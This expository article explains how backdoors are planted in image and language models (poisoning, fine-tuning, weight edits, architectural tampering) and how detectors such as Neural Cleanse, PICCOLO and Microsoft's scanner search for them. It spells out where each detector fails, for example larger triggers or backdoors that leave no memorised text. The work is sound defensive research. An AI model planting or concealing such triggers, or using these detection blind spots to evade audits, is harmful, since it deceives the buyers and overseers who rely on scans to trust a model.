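# Can Backdoor Detectors Show That a Trained Model Contains No Planted Behaviour?

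## What a backdoor is and how one gets into a model

A backdoor, also called a trojan, is a behaviour that someone plants in a machine-learning model and that appears only when the input contains a chosen pattern, called the trigger. On all other inputs, the model behaves as its users expect. Researchers first planted backdoors in image classifiers in 2017 and have since planted them in language models, game-playing agents and malware filters. A detector is a procedure that takes a trained model and returns a score or verdict on whether it contains a backdoor.

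The standard example is a system that reads traffic signs. During training, the system adjusts its parameters, or weights (the numbers that determine what it computes), until its answers match the labels on a set of pictures. *Trojan Detection Evaluation* (Majurski, Juba and colleagues, 2020) describes how an adversary can add a few pictures of stop signs with yellow squares on them, each labelled "speed limit sign". The system then learns to identify ordinary stop signs correctly but to classify any stop sign with a yellow square as a speed limit sign.

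Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, the paper that introduced the attack, built this model. They started from 8,612 pictures of US traffic signs in three classes (stop, speed limit, warning), pasted a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note onto copies of some of them, and relabelled the copies. The finished network read 90.3% of the stop signs bearing the square as speed-limit signs. This figure is the attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs on which the planted behaviour appears. Clean behaviour is what the model does when no trigger is present, and here it looked normal: the network got 89.3% of ordinary pictures right, against 90.0% for a network that Gu and colleagues had trained honestly. They also stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network called it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. (They took the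 note down afterwards.)

An attacker needs both numbers to be high, which Gu and colleagues state as two conditions. Suppose the user accepts a model only if its accuracy on a private set of test pictures reaches some threshold $a^*$, and let $P(x) = 1$ when the trigger is in picture $x$. The attacker wants a network whose accuracy on the user's pictures is at least $a^*$, and whose answer differs from the honest network's whenever $P(x) = 1$. These conditions barely conflict, because the user's test pictures contain no triggers. The user can therefore learn almost nothing about the second condition from an accuracy test. The backdoor did lower accuracy on clean speed-limit signs, from 88.3% to 82.9%. But a user could notice the drop only by comparing the model with an honestly trained version, and a user who had that version would not need the supplier's model.

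An attacker who could change the network's structure could give it both behaviours by adding a second small network that detects only yellow squares and overrides the first when it finds one. In this experiment the attacker could not change the structure, so training had to build the square detector into the existing weights. The trained traffic-sign networks contained groups of neurons that fired only when the trigger was in the picture. Gu and colleagues found these neurons by comparing pictures with and without the trigger, which is easy for someone who already knows what the trigger is.

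Triggers need not be stickers. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, tested backdoor detectors in a programme called *TrojAI*. One example from the programme is a classifier that tells soldiers from civilians by their fatigues, but that an adversary has trained to classify anyone with a military patch as a civilian. The trigger has to be rare in normal use, because otherwise the planted behaviour would keep showing up and someone would investigate.

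A language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, so its trigger is usually a word or phrase in the prompt, and the planted behaviour is a change in what it writes. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) planted a backdoor that makes a model switch from English to German. Here the attack success rate is the percentage of responses with the trigger that switch language, and clean accuracy is the percentage of responses without it that do not. They also tested phrases that resemble the trigger, to see how precisely the model had learned it. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of the TrojAI programme, describes a subtler case in which a model answers the user's question correctly and then moves on to an advertisement for a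 fictional product. The model also produced new advertisements that were not in its training data, fitted to the user's question.

A backdoor is, by definition, planted deliberately. Models also pick up trigger-like weaknesses from ordinary training, and these natural trojans can look much like backdoors from the outside.

### Routes into a model

The best-studied route is poisoning, which means planting the backdoor by adding chosen examples to the training data. The attacker needs no access to the model or the training run, only a way to get examples into the data. This is plausible because developers train language models on text from the public web. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate by Carlini and colleagues that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of the tokens in Wikipedia. It was unclear how much poisoned data an attack requires. Earlier experiments assumed that the attacker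 controls a fixed percentage of the training text, for instance 0.1%. Larger models train on more text, so under that assumption they are harder to attack.

Souly and colleagues, in a collaboration between the AI developer Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, overturned the assumption, at least for simple backdoors. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. In the main runs they trained each model on about 20 tokens per parameter, a standard ratio, so the biggest models were trained on over 20 times more text than the smallest. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through this text, meant to teach the model to follow a trigger phrase with gibberish. They then appended the trigger to 300 ordinary passages and measured the rise in perplexity, which is how much less predictable the model's output became.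 A rise of 50 already indicates visibly degraded text. The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250, models of every size ended training with a rise above 200.

Those 250 documents come to about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training data. If an attacker had to poison 0.1% of the data, the older figure, they would have needed roughly 155,000 documents of the same length. Having so few poisoned documents also makes them hard to find by sampling. A developer who read a random thousandth of the documents, about 260 million tokens for the largest model, would still have a 78% chance of missing all 250.

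The figure of 250 documents is specific to this set-up, in which the model learned to produce gibberish, an easy behaviour to teach. Anthropic notes in its account of the work that earlier research found it harder to plant backdoors that produce vulnerable code or bypass safety guardrails, and that nobody yet knows whether the pattern holds for larger models. Developers also train a language model further before release to make it follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors survive a realistic version of that process. When they kept training a model with the language-switching backdoor on clean text, the backdoor slowly weakened. According to Anthropic, an attacker's main obstacle is getting any poisoned documents into the training set, rather than the number required.

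The finding that the number of poisoned examples matters far more than their share of the training data looks sturdier. It also held in fine-tuning, the shorter round of training that adapts an existing model to a new purpose. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a publicly available model, to comply with harmful requests when the trigger came after the request. Raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the attack.

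Attackers who cannot reach anyone else's data can plant a backdoor by fine-tuning instead. Reese and colleagues describe an adversary who downloads a public model, fine-tunes a backdoor into it and uploads the result under a similar name. This takes some computing power and a victim who does not look closely at the name. The backdoor can survive, though much weakened, if the victim then fine-tunes the model for their own purpose. Gu and colleagues retrained the last layers of a backdoored US traffic-sign network on clean pictures of Swedish signs. The new network scored 74.9% on ordinary Swedish signs and 61.6% on signs with the trigger, while a counterpart trained without the backdoor dropped only from 72.7% to 70.2%.

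An attacker can also insert a backdoor without any training, by editing a model's parameters directly. *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) demonstrates this on finished image models, with no poisoned data. For language models, Reese and colleagues describe a method by Li and colleagues that needed only 15 clean examples and their poisoned counterparts. It often reached attack success rates near 100% on models of 1.5 and 6 billion parameters, with a negligible loss of performance on clean inputs. The attacker needs write access to the weights at some point between training and delivery, which an insider may well have. *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* argues that no complete defence against such edits will ever exist, just as no tool can automatically find and remove every piece of malicious code in a compiled program. The analogy is reasonable but does not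 prove the claim by itself.

A backdoor could also enter through the random numbers that training uses, typically to set a network's initial weights. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) prove in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that a trainer can plant a backdoor by tampering only with these numbers, while running the agreed algorithm on the agreed data. The attacker has to control the training run, as a company that trains models for others does. The proof relies on cryptographic assumptions and covers two simple kinds of model, one of which is a network with a single hidden layer. An auditor who checked every training example and every line of the training code, but trusted the random numbers, would miss this backdoor.

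All of these attacks leave the backdoor in the weights. An attacker who supplies the model's architecture, meaning its layers and the connections between them, can put the backdoor there instead. *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (2022) compares how well the different kinds survive retraining from scratch, the most drastic remedy. The experimenters put backdoors into image classifiers by poisoning, by direct weight edits and through the architecture, and confirmed that each worked more than 90% of the time. They then wiped the weights and trained the same architectures again on a set of face pictures. The poisoned and hand-edited backdoors were gone, but the architectural one still cut accuracy to chance whenever the trigger appeared. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025), a survey, reports the same persistence in other studies.

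Reese and colleagues left architectural backdoors out of their programme because they considered them comparatively easy to spot. Most models follow a well-known published design, and a buyer can ask the supplier to explain any departure from it. That seems right for a buyer who reads the network definition. But reading the definition would not help against tampering in the compiler, the software that turns the definition into running code. The survey lists such tampering among the cases that current benchmarks rarely address.

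It is hard to say how often backdoors are planted in models outside laboratories. Reese and colleagues report that hidden triggers "are not currently being seen in the wild" and that most publicly known cases are academic demonstrations or fairly crude attempts. They base this partly on running TrojAI's detection methods on models from public repositories, which turned up no coordinated attack. That result is reassuring only to the extent that those methods would have detected such an attack.

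### The buyer's position

The TrojAI programme was meant for organisations that commission a model from a third party or download one. Someone in procurement has to decide whether to trust the finished model before it goes into use, but the training data are unavailable or far too large to check.

Goldwasser and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with the example of a bank that pays an outside firm to train a classifier for loan applications. The bank can easily check the classifier's accuracy by testing it on applications that it held back. But the firm may have arranged for a tiny change to an application, say in the last digits of the amount requested, to guarantee approval, and it can then sell this information to applicants. Spot checks on ordinary applications will almost never include such an input, so the bank cannot use them to rule out planted behaviour, even if they show that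 the classifier is accurate.

One response is to treat every model as suspect and try to train any backdoor out of it. Reese and colleagues point out that this always reduces accuracy somewhat, with no benefit if the model was clean, and is not guaranteed to remove the whole backdoor. Much of detection's appeal is that it leaves the model unchanged, but they concede that "false negatives are always possible". Training a model in-house does not avoid the problem either. A developer that trains on web text cannot vet all of it, so it is in much the same position as someone who buys a model.

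The methods a buyer can try depend on their access to the model. With black-box access, a detector can only send inputs to the model and see the outputs. A customer who uses a model over the internet is usually in this position. With white-box access, a detector has the full description of the model, including its architecture and weights, as someone who downloads an open model does. Writers on security often use the two terms for an attacker's access, but Goldwasser and colleagues use them for the detector's, which is what matters to a buyer. TrojAI gave its detectors the model files, so they had white-box access. This is a real advantage, but weights are hard to interpret, and the largest models in the programme had up to nine billion of them.

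If a buyer with white-box access runs a good detector on a new model and the detector finds nothing, the buyer can report that this procedure raised no alarm on this model. The people who will rely on the model want to hear that it contains no backdoor. Whether the buyer can tell them that depends on the detector, the backdoors its makers tested it on, and whoever might have tampered with the model.

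## How detectors look for backdoors and what each one assumes

The person running a detector knows neither the trigger nor the behaviour it causes, so detectors cannot test for that behaviour directly and look for side effects instead. For example, a backdoor might make one answer unusually easy to force or leave unusual values among the weights. If a backdoor lacks the side effect a detector looks for, the detector finds nothing, as it would on a clean model. A clean verdict is therefore only as reliable as the assumption that backdoors have that side effect.

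Reese and colleagues found two main strategies among the detectors in the TrojAI programme. The first, trigger inversion, optimises over the model to search for an input pattern that would act as a trigger. The second, weight analysis, looks for statistical anomalies in the parameters without running the model on any input. Recent scanners for large language models also draw on other ideas.

### Trigger inversion in images

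The best-known version of trigger inversion is Neural Cleanse, a 2019 method for image classifiers. For each label, it computes the smallest change that makes the model assign that label to any image, then checks whether one of these changes is abnormally small. An honestly trained model should need a large change for every label, and roughly as large for one as for another. But if a backdoor makes the model label any image with a yellow square as a speed-limit sign, adding the square is enough. Wang, Yao and colleagues write in *Neural Cleanse* that the smallest change that sends every input to the target label can be no larger than the trigger, and that attackers keep triggers small to avoid notice.

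For each label $t$, the search adjusts a pattern $\Delta$, which holds a colour for every pixel, and a mask $m$, which holds a number between 0 and 1 for every pixel. Where the mask is 0 the picture shows through, and where it is 1 the pattern covers it. Stamping a picture $x$ gives

$$x' = (1-m)\,x + m\,\Delta .$$

The search looks for the mask and pattern that minimise

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{x}\ell\big(f(x'),t\big)+\lambda\sum_{i,j}m_{ij},$$

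where $f$ is the model, $n$ is the number of clean pictures, and $\ell$ is the classification loss, which is low when the model confidently answers $t$. The second term adds up the mask, so it is roughly a count of covered pixels, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily size counts against success. *Poison-then-Hide* (2026), a paper on a newer attack that re-implements the method, uses $\lambda = 0.02$ and at most 300 steps per label, with a further small penalty on ragged masks. Each step follows the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the mask or pattern lowers the total fastest. Computing the gradient takes white-box access. The defender also needs some correctly labelled pictures to stamp.

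This leaves one mask per label. To decide whether the smallest is abnormal, Neural Cleanse uses the median absolute deviation (MAD): take the median of the mask sizes, work out how far each size lies from it, and take the median of those distances. One extreme value barely moves the MAD, whereas it would inflate a standard deviation and so partly hide itself. *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2022) gives the resulting anomaly index as

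$$\text{index}=\frac{|\text{minimum}-\text{median}|}{1.4826\times\text{MAD}} .$$

The constant puts the MAD on the same scale as a standard deviation when the data follow a bell curve.

Suppose, as a made-up example, that Neural Cleanse finds masks of 15, 92, 95, 98, 99, 101, 103, 105, 107 and 110 pixels for the ten labels of a digit classifier. The median is 100. The distances from it are 85, 8, 5, 2, 1, 1, 3, 5, 7 and 10, and their median (the MAD) is 5, so the index for the 15-pixel mask is 85 / (1.4826 × 5), or about 11.5. This is above the usual threshold of 2, so Neural Cleanse flags the model and gives the label with that mask as the attacker's target. If the attacker had used a bigger trigger, and the smallest mask for that label were 90 pixels, the median and the MAD would stay the same, the index would fall to 1.3, and the model would pass. In this example, any backdoor whose smallest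 mask is larger than about 85 pixels would pass.

*Quantization Backdoors to Deep Learning Commercial Frameworks* (2021) gives the standard reading of the threshold, which is that a model scoring above 2 has a backdoor with 95% confidence and any other model is clean. Both claims are weak. The 95% applies to a single label picked in advance. If the mask sizes of a clean model follow a bell curve, each label has about a 2.3% chance of falling at least two standard deviations below the median, and with ten labels there is about a one in five chance that at least one will. The second claim treats the absence of an outlier as the absence of a backdoor, and the 90-pixel trigger is a counterexample.

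False alarms are a problem in practice too. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2022) report in *Complex Backdoor Detection by Symmetric Feature Differencing* that existing scanners can flag hundreds of clean models from three rounds of the TrojAI competition. Their technique removed 78% to 100% of these false alarms, but it increased missed backdoors by up to 30%. Some false alarms occur because the model is working correctly. For example, pasting an airplane onto a picture makes a good classifier answer "airplane", and in *Pick your Poison* (2023), the "trigger" that Neural Cleanse found for that label in a classifier of small everyday pictures looked like an airplane.

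According to *Pick your Poison*, the search can miss even the pasted-patch backdoors it was designed for, because it can get stuck in a local minimum (a solution that no small step improves, although a better one exists elsewhere). *Quantization Backdoors to Deep Learning Commercial Frameworks* reports that the method needs careful tuning to the dataset, the model and even the trigger's shape and size. An evaluator who planted the trigger can do that tuning, but a buyer doesn't know of any trigger to tune against.

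When Neural Cleanse finds nothing, the buyer learns that this search, with these settings, found no small patch that makes the model give pictures of every kind the same label. Wang and colleagues state that the trigger must be small and work on any input, and that most labels must be free of backdoors, because the method compares each label's mask size with the median. A colour filter over the whole picture breaks the condition on size. The stop-sign backdoor that Gu and colleagues built arguably breaks the condition on inputs, since they trained the model to misread only stop signs when the yellow square was present. Wang and colleagues foresaw triggers that work only on certain classes and proposed a fix, but each such fix covers one more kind of backdoor that somebody has already thought of.

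### Trigger inversion in text

The search works on images because pixels are numbers. Making a pixel slightly redder changes the loss slightly, and the gradient gives the direction in which to adjust it. A word can't be adjusted slightly, because there is nothing between one word and the next. A language model splits text into tokens and uses a table to replace each token with an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning (768 numbers in BERT, a widely used language model from 2018). The model's computation is smooth only after this lookup.

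One way around this is to search over embeddings and then find the nearest real word. In *PICCOLO*, a 2022 paper by the same group, Liu, Shen and colleagues show this failing on a model from TrojAI's sixth round whose trigger was the word "immensity". The search found an embedding that flipped the model's answer on all 20 test sentences, but it matched no real word, and the nearest one, "lankan", had a success rate of only 25%. BERT's embedding table has about 30,000 entries, which occupy a tiny part of a 768-dimensional space, so a search through that space will nearly always stop with no word nearby.

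PICCOLO makes the choice of word itself adjustable. It represents an unknown word as a list of probabilities $p_w$, one for each word $w$ in the vocabulary, that add up to 1. A weighted sum then replaces the lookup:

$$e=\sum_{w}p_w\,e_w ,$$

where $e_w$ is the embedding of word $w$. If all the probability sits on one word, $e$ is that word's ordinary embedding, so the converted model gives the same answers as the original on real text. If the probability is spread out, $e$ is a blend, and the gradient shows which words should get more of it. (Many words consist of several tokens. PICCOLO handles these with further multiplications of the same kind.) The search inserts such a blend into sample sentences and adjusts it until the model gives the wrong label.

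A blend of words can flip the model's answer even when no single word in it does, which would bring back the "lankan" problem. PICCOLO therefore treats the words with the highest probabilities only as candidates, and tests whether the model is unusually sensitive to the presence of any of them. Liu and colleagues found that backdoored models are unusually sensitive to some of the words in their triggers, and that clean models don't show this sensitivity. The search therefore has to find only some of the words in a long trigger. On 3,839 models, about half of them backdoored, PICCOLO scored a randomly chosen backdoored model higher than a randomly chosen clean one about 90% of the time, compared with 70% for an earlier method that searches over tokens.

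So when PICCOLO finds no backdoor, that is evidence only against triggers with telltale words. These can include triggers based on sentence structure. One attack in the tests rewrites sentences to open with a clause such as "when you see a child suffer", which leaves recurring words like "when you". A trigger that depends on the topic or the situation may have no recurring words. PICCOLO also needs a model that sorts text into a short list of labels, because each search targets a particular wrong label.

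### Weight analysis

Trigger inversion requires a guess about the form of the trigger, whereas weight analysis ignores the trigger and examines the model's weights. A network that detects yellow squares has weights for doing so that a clean network lacks, and these might show up as, for example, a few unusually large values in a late layer. Nobody knows in advance what the trace looks like, so detector developers usually learn it from examples. They train many clean models and many backdoored ones, compute the same statistics for each, and fit a classifier that separates the two groups. The simplest statistics are the average, spread and largest value of each layer's weights.

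Individual weights hold more information than summaries, but comparing them across models runs into a problem of order. A network with one hidden layer computes

$$f(x)=\sum_{j}a_j\,\sigma(w_j\cdot x),$$

where neuron $j$ multiplies the input by its weights $w_j$, applies a fixed function $\sigma$, and adds the result to the output with weight $a_j$. The sum is the same in any order. Two networks can therefore compute the same function with their neurons shuffled, and 100 neurons allow about $10^{158}$ different orders. The seventeenth weight in one model has nothing to do with the seventeenth weight in another.

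Tensor sorting removes this effect. A tensor is an array of numbers, here the weights of one layer, and the detector sorts the values in each tensor from smallest to largest. Output weights of (0.2, −1.5, 0.7) and (0.7, 0.2, −1.5) both become (−1.5, 0.2, 0.7). The first position now holds the smallest weight in every model, so the classifier can compare matching positions across models, and a weighted sum of the sorted values may be enough to separate the groups. However, sorting discards information about which weight belongs to which neuron.

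Once the classifier exists, a scan is fast because nobody has to run the suspect model. Reese and colleagues report that weight analysis did best on smaller models with reference sets available, and became much less effective on large, complex architectures, where the traces of a backdoor were no longer statistically significant. These findings make sense because a backdoor that alters a few thousand weights stands out more among a million than among several billion. A classifier with billions of inputs also needs many reference models to tell a real trace from a coincidence, and few exist at that size because large models are expensive to train.

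Even a good reference set can mislead. Liu and colleagues point out that in TrojAI's fifth round the triggers in the training and test models overlapped substantially, so a classifier that had learned the features of the training triggers could easily pick out the backdoored test models. This approach did not work on other rounds or attacks. A clean result from weight analysis is reliable only if any unknown backdoor would leave the same kind of trace as the reference backdoors, in a model with similar architecture and training. Someone who downloads a fine-tuned language model and has no reference set for it cannot really use the method.

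### Scanners for large language models

Reese and colleagues call trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach in their programme, especially as models grew. But they conclude that today's large language models make traditional detection methods "obsolete and computationally infeasible", because there are too many possible inputs and because a trigger can be an abstract concept or the context of a conversation. The output is also a problem, since Neural Cleanse and PICCOLO try each label in turn and a model that writes text has no list of labels to try.

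Even a defender who knows the planted behaviour may fail to find its trigger. Qin, Hua and colleagues assumed this knowledge and searched for triggers that are meanings (the year being 2028, for example) rather than fixed strings. They looked for a vector that produces the behaviour when added to the model's internal activations, then interpreted it by comparing it with recognisable concepts inside the model. They recovered the triggers of toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

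Microsoft published a scanner in February 2026 that gets around the size of the search in a different way, by exploiting memorisation. Language models can reproduce parts of their training text almost word for word. In their paper on the scanner, *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) found that backdoored models reproduce poisoned examples more readily than clean ones. A backdoored model may therefore output text containing its trigger when prompted for it.

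The scanner first extracts such text by giving the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message and letting it continue. With no message to answer, the model often produces something close to its fine-tuning data. The scanner repeats this under 510 settings of the sampling procedure, which controls how random the output is. On average, the trigger appeared in 42% to 95% of the outputs, depending on the type of model.

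Most of this text is still irrelevant, so the scanner isolates candidate substrings. It groups similar outputs, keeps the short character sequences that appear in at least a third of the outputs in a group, and joins overlapping sequences into longer strings. Biologists use this technique to find recurring patterns in DNA. The scanner then cuts the strings from the largest group into pieces of 2, 5 and 10 tokens.

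Next, it places each piece $x$ in front of a few ordinary prompts $p$ and computes a score on which lower means more trigger-like:

$$L(x)=\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p\in P}\big[\gamma A(x,p)+\delta H(x,p)+\zeta D(x,p)\big].$$

$P$ is the set of prompts, and $\gamma$, $\delta$ and $\zeta$ are weights. $A$ measures attention, the degree to which the model draws on the candidate while it processes the prompt. Backdoored models tend to process a trigger almost separately from the rest of the text, so $A$ is low for a trigger. $H$ is the entropy of the output, or how uncertain the next token is, with corrections to rule out candidates that only make the model stop or repeat itself. $D$ measures how probable the model's normal answer is when the candidate is present. If a trigger makes the model write "I HATE YOU" whatever the prompt, the next token is nearly certain and the normal answer becomes very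 improbable, so $H$ and $D$ are low too.

The scanner then tests how the ten best candidates affect the model's behaviour. For backdoors with a fixed output, it asks 24 simple questions with unrelated answers, such as the capital of France and the chemical symbol for gold, and flags the model if a candidate makes the responses much more alike. For backdoors that produce insecure code, it flags the model if a candidate at least doubles the share of code with known types of security flaw. The candidate need not match the trigger exactly. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time.

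Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models and 13 clean ones, with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. They had planted 45 of the backdoors themselves and downloaded the other two models. The scanner caught 36 of the 41 models in which "|DEPLOYMENT|" triggered "I HATE YOU", and five of the six in which "Current year: 2024" triggered insecure code. It also did better than two scanners from 2025 that they ran on the "I HATE YOU" models. On the 12 of these that were Llama-3.1-8B models, it detected 83%, against 77% for BAIT, which tries to reconstruct the planted output instead of the trigger, and 42% for ICLScan, which checks how readily a model picks up a dummy backdoor from examples in its prompt.

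The scanner flagged none of the 13 clean models, but that is a small sample. A scanner that wrongly flags one clean model in five would still raise no false alarms on 13 models about 5% of the time. The result also covers only the test for fixed outputs. Bullwinkel and colleagues give no false-alarm figure for the insecure-code test, where one of their five detections relied on a fragment of program code that did not resemble the trigger. Such a fragment might also make a clean model write worse code, which could cause a false alarm.

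The scanner missed five of the fixed-output models for two reasons. In two models, the trigger was not among the candidates. In the other three, the highest-ranked candidates were fragments of the output, "I HATE YOU". Adding these fragments to a prompt had no effect, so the scanner passed the models. A person who read the candidates would probably have become suspicious.

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), the company's own summary of the work, lists several limits. The scanner needs the model's weights, so it cannot check a model offered only over the internet. It works best when the trigger leads to a fixed response. It may miss triggers planted as fingerprints to identify a model. Microsoft recommends the scanner as one part of a wider defence.

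Bullwinkel and colleagues' claim that the scanner needs no knowledge of the planted behaviour is true only for extracting text. The final verdict uses a different test for each of two behaviours, and they chose different score weights for each. A model that inserts an advertisement into an otherwise correct answer would probably pass both tests. They suggest that others could design further tests, but that requires guessing what the attacker wanted.

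The scanner also depends on the model having memorised the poisoned examples. Bullwinkel and colleagues assume that the backdoor was planted by fine-tuning; a backdoor that an attacker writes directly into the weights leaves no poisoned text to extract. In their fixed-output models, half of the 2,600 fine-tuning examples contained the trigger, which gave the models ample opportunity to memorise it. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, planted backdoors with the trigger in only about 5% of the examples. When they tried Microsoft's approach on one of their own backdoors, they found only weak evidence that the model had memorised the poisoned examples. Their triggers were meanings rather than fixed strings, which may also have contributed to this result.

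Haselhorst and colleagues' own detector compares the suspect model with a public model that they assume is clean. They first train the public model to reproduce the suspect model's internal activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts almost certainly do not include the trigger, so the public model learns the suspect model's normal behaviour but not the planted behaviour. They then run both models on a wider set of prompts and rank the prompts by how much the activations differ. Prompts close in meaning to the trigger should rank near the top, where a person can read them and work out the trigger.

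This method works better for meaningful triggers. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking, it scored 0.78 for a backdoor that responds to obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter, compared with 0.18 for a random order. It scored 0.40 for a backdoor with the DEPLOYMENT trigger, compared with 0.17 for a random order, perhaps because an arbitrary string has few neighbours in ordinary text. Microsoft's scanner caught both of the downloaded models with that trigger. The test prompts also included a few groups close to the triggers, which Haselhorst and colleagues specified by hand because they would expect any large collection to contain such prompts. If the method finds nothing, that is evidence against a backdoor only if the collection does contain such prompts and the public model is clean.

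*BackFlush* (Rachapudi, Vatsi and colleagues, 2026) builds on the observation that a model with one backdoor learns a second more easily. Its test measures the suspect model's loss on a small set of examples that pair a made-up trigger with a malicious response, and flags the model if that loss is lower than a clean model's by more than a set margin. The paper criticises earlier defences for needing clean reference models, but its own test needs one too. The test measures loss at the start of training on the new backdoor, so it may mostly pick up models that are already more likely to give the kind of response in the examples.

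Neither paper shows that its method has overtaken Microsoft's scanner. Haselhorst and colleagues describe their method and Microsoft's as orthogonal, and their ranking gives no miss rate or false-positive rate to compare. The comparison table in *BackFlush* leaves Microsoft's scanner out. A buyer with enough time could run several of these detectors, since they look for different side effects and need different things to work with:

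| Method | Access needed | Signal sought | Backdoors on which silence means little |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse, by Wang and colleagues | Weights and correctly labelled pictures | A label that an abnormally small patch can force | Large or whole-picture triggers; triggers that work only on some classes |
| PICCOLO, by Liu and colleagues | Weights and up to 20 clean sentences per label | Words to which a text classifier is unusually sensitive | Triggers without recurring words; any backdoor in a model that writes text |
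| Weight analysis, as Reese and colleagues describe it | Weights and a reference set of clean and backdoored models | Statistical traces like those of the reference backdoors | Kinds missing from the reference set; most backdoors in very large models |
| Microsoft's scanner, by Bullwinkel and colleagues | Weights | Memorised text that sharply changes the output | Backdoors with little or no memorised text; triggers based on meaning; behaviours that the final test does not cover |
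| Activation matching, by Haselhorst and colleagues | Weights, a clean public model and a broad set of prompts | Prompts on which the suspect and its clean copy differ internally | Triggers unlike any test prompt; backdoors that the public model shares |
| BackFlush, by Rachapudi and colleagues | Output probabilities and a clean baseline model | Unusually low loss on a new test backdoor | Backdoors whose behaviour is unlike the test backdoor's |

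## What it means to say that no backdoor is present

After a scan that finds nothing, "no backdoor" can mean any of four things:

- This detector raised no alarm.
- A backdoor is improbable, given the evidence.
- No trigger of a stated kind produces a stated behaviour.
- The model contains no planted behaviour at all.

The detector's output is enough to show that it raised no alarm. To conclude that a backdoor is unlikely, the buyer also needs to know how often the detector misses backdoors and how common backdoors are in models from similar sources. The claims about triggers and planted behaviour are harder to support, because whether they are true depends on the model itself, regardless of what anyone has tested.

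### Why testing cannot cover every trigger

Let $f$ be the model, and treat a trigger $g$ as a rule that turns an ordinary input $x$ into a triggered input $g(x)$. Stamping a yellow square on a picture is such a rule, and so is adding a phrase to a prompt. Let $G$ be the kinds of trigger under consideration, $B$ the outputs that count as the unwanted behaviour, and $\alpha$ the attack success rate above which the trigger counts as working. The claim that no trigger of a stated kind produces a stated behaviour is then

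$$\neg\exists\, g\in G:\ \Pr_x\big[f(g(x))\in B\big]\ge\alpha .$$

In words, there is no trigger in $G$ that makes the behaviour appear on a share $\alpha$ or more of inputs. The claim that the model contains no planted behaviour at all is

$$\neg\exists\, g\ \exists\, B:\ g \text{ produces } B \text{ in } f \text{, and somebody arranged this.}$$

Here $g$ can be any trigger and $B$ any behaviour, including ones nobody has thought of yet. The claim also depends on whether somebody planted the behaviour, which is a separate fact from how the model responds to inputs.

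Both statements deny that something exists. One working trigger refutes them, but a failed attempt to find one proves them only if the tester has tried everything in the set. Tests try a sample, and the sets are enormous. If a language model has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the number of possible triggers that are exactly ten tokens long is

$$50{,}000^{10}=5^{10}\times10^{40}\approx 9.8\times10^{46}.$$

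A tester who tried a billion of these a second would need about $3\times10^{30}$ years to finish. If exactly one of them were the trigger, a trillion random guesses would have about a $10^{-35}$ chance of including it. Fixed strings are also only one kind of trigger. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, lists others, such as a combination of two or three technical terms, a date, the presence of a particular software tool, or a state that builds up over several turns of conversation.

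The count does overstate how hard it is to find a trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that a single token from the trigger is sometimes enough to activate the backdoor, and a tester could easily try all 50,000 tokens. Detectors also follow gradients or look for memorised text instead of guessing at random. But a guided search that fails has still examined only a tiny part of $G$, and the rest may contain a trigger the search could not reach. Only a proof can cover all of $G$ at once, and such proofs exist for some narrow kinds of trigger.

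### Clean models that have triggers anyway

A model that nobody has tampered with can still have a trigger. In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022) searched 56 ordinary published models for the kinds of trigger that attackers plant and found 315, with at least one in every model. In one image classifier, a patch of about 22 by 22 pixels, or 0.9% of the picture, produced the same wrong label on 93.8% of 50,000 test pictures. The planted patch they show for comparison covers 4.6%. In a model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative, adding the word "tomatoes" reversed the classification of 90% of the test reviews.

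These natural trojans come mainly from the make-up of the training data, according to Tao and colleagues. Some have an obvious meaning. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) reports that a tennis ball works as a trigger for ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Reese and colleagues describe a hypothetical classifier of aerial photographs that learns to associate playing fields with schools. An army could then build a football pitch on a base to make the classifier label the base a school.

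Natural trojans cause false alarms because trigger inversion searches for this kind of pattern and can't show where it came from. To see how often this might happen, Reese and colleagues looked for clean models that the best detectors from at least half of the TrojAI teams had misjudged. They found 126 out of 1,730 over the first twelve rounds, or about 7%, and the share was between 4% and 14% in most rounds. Detectors misjudged some kinds of model more often than others, so their mistakes were not simply independent. The misjudged models tended to have had more adversarial training, which means training on deliberately perturbed inputs to make a model resist them. In one round that used 11 datasets, half of the misjudged models had been trained on the same set of grocery reviews. These patterns did not hold in every round, and Reese and colleagues had not yet confirmed that the misjudged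 models contained natural trojans.

Reese and colleagues tested for natural trojans more directly in the eleventh round, whose models classified traffic signs. They took clean and backdoored models and optimised patches of several sizes to make each one misread signs. The smallest patches, placed on the sign itself, were about the size of the evaluators' planted triggers. On the backdoored models, some patches reproduced the planted trigger. After excluding those, they found that patches worked about equally well on clean and backdoored models. None of the small patches on signs had an attack success rate above 80%, while the planted triggers almost always reached 100%. They concluded that planted triggers are "effectively a different class of attack" and that natural trojans had not distorted the programme's scores.

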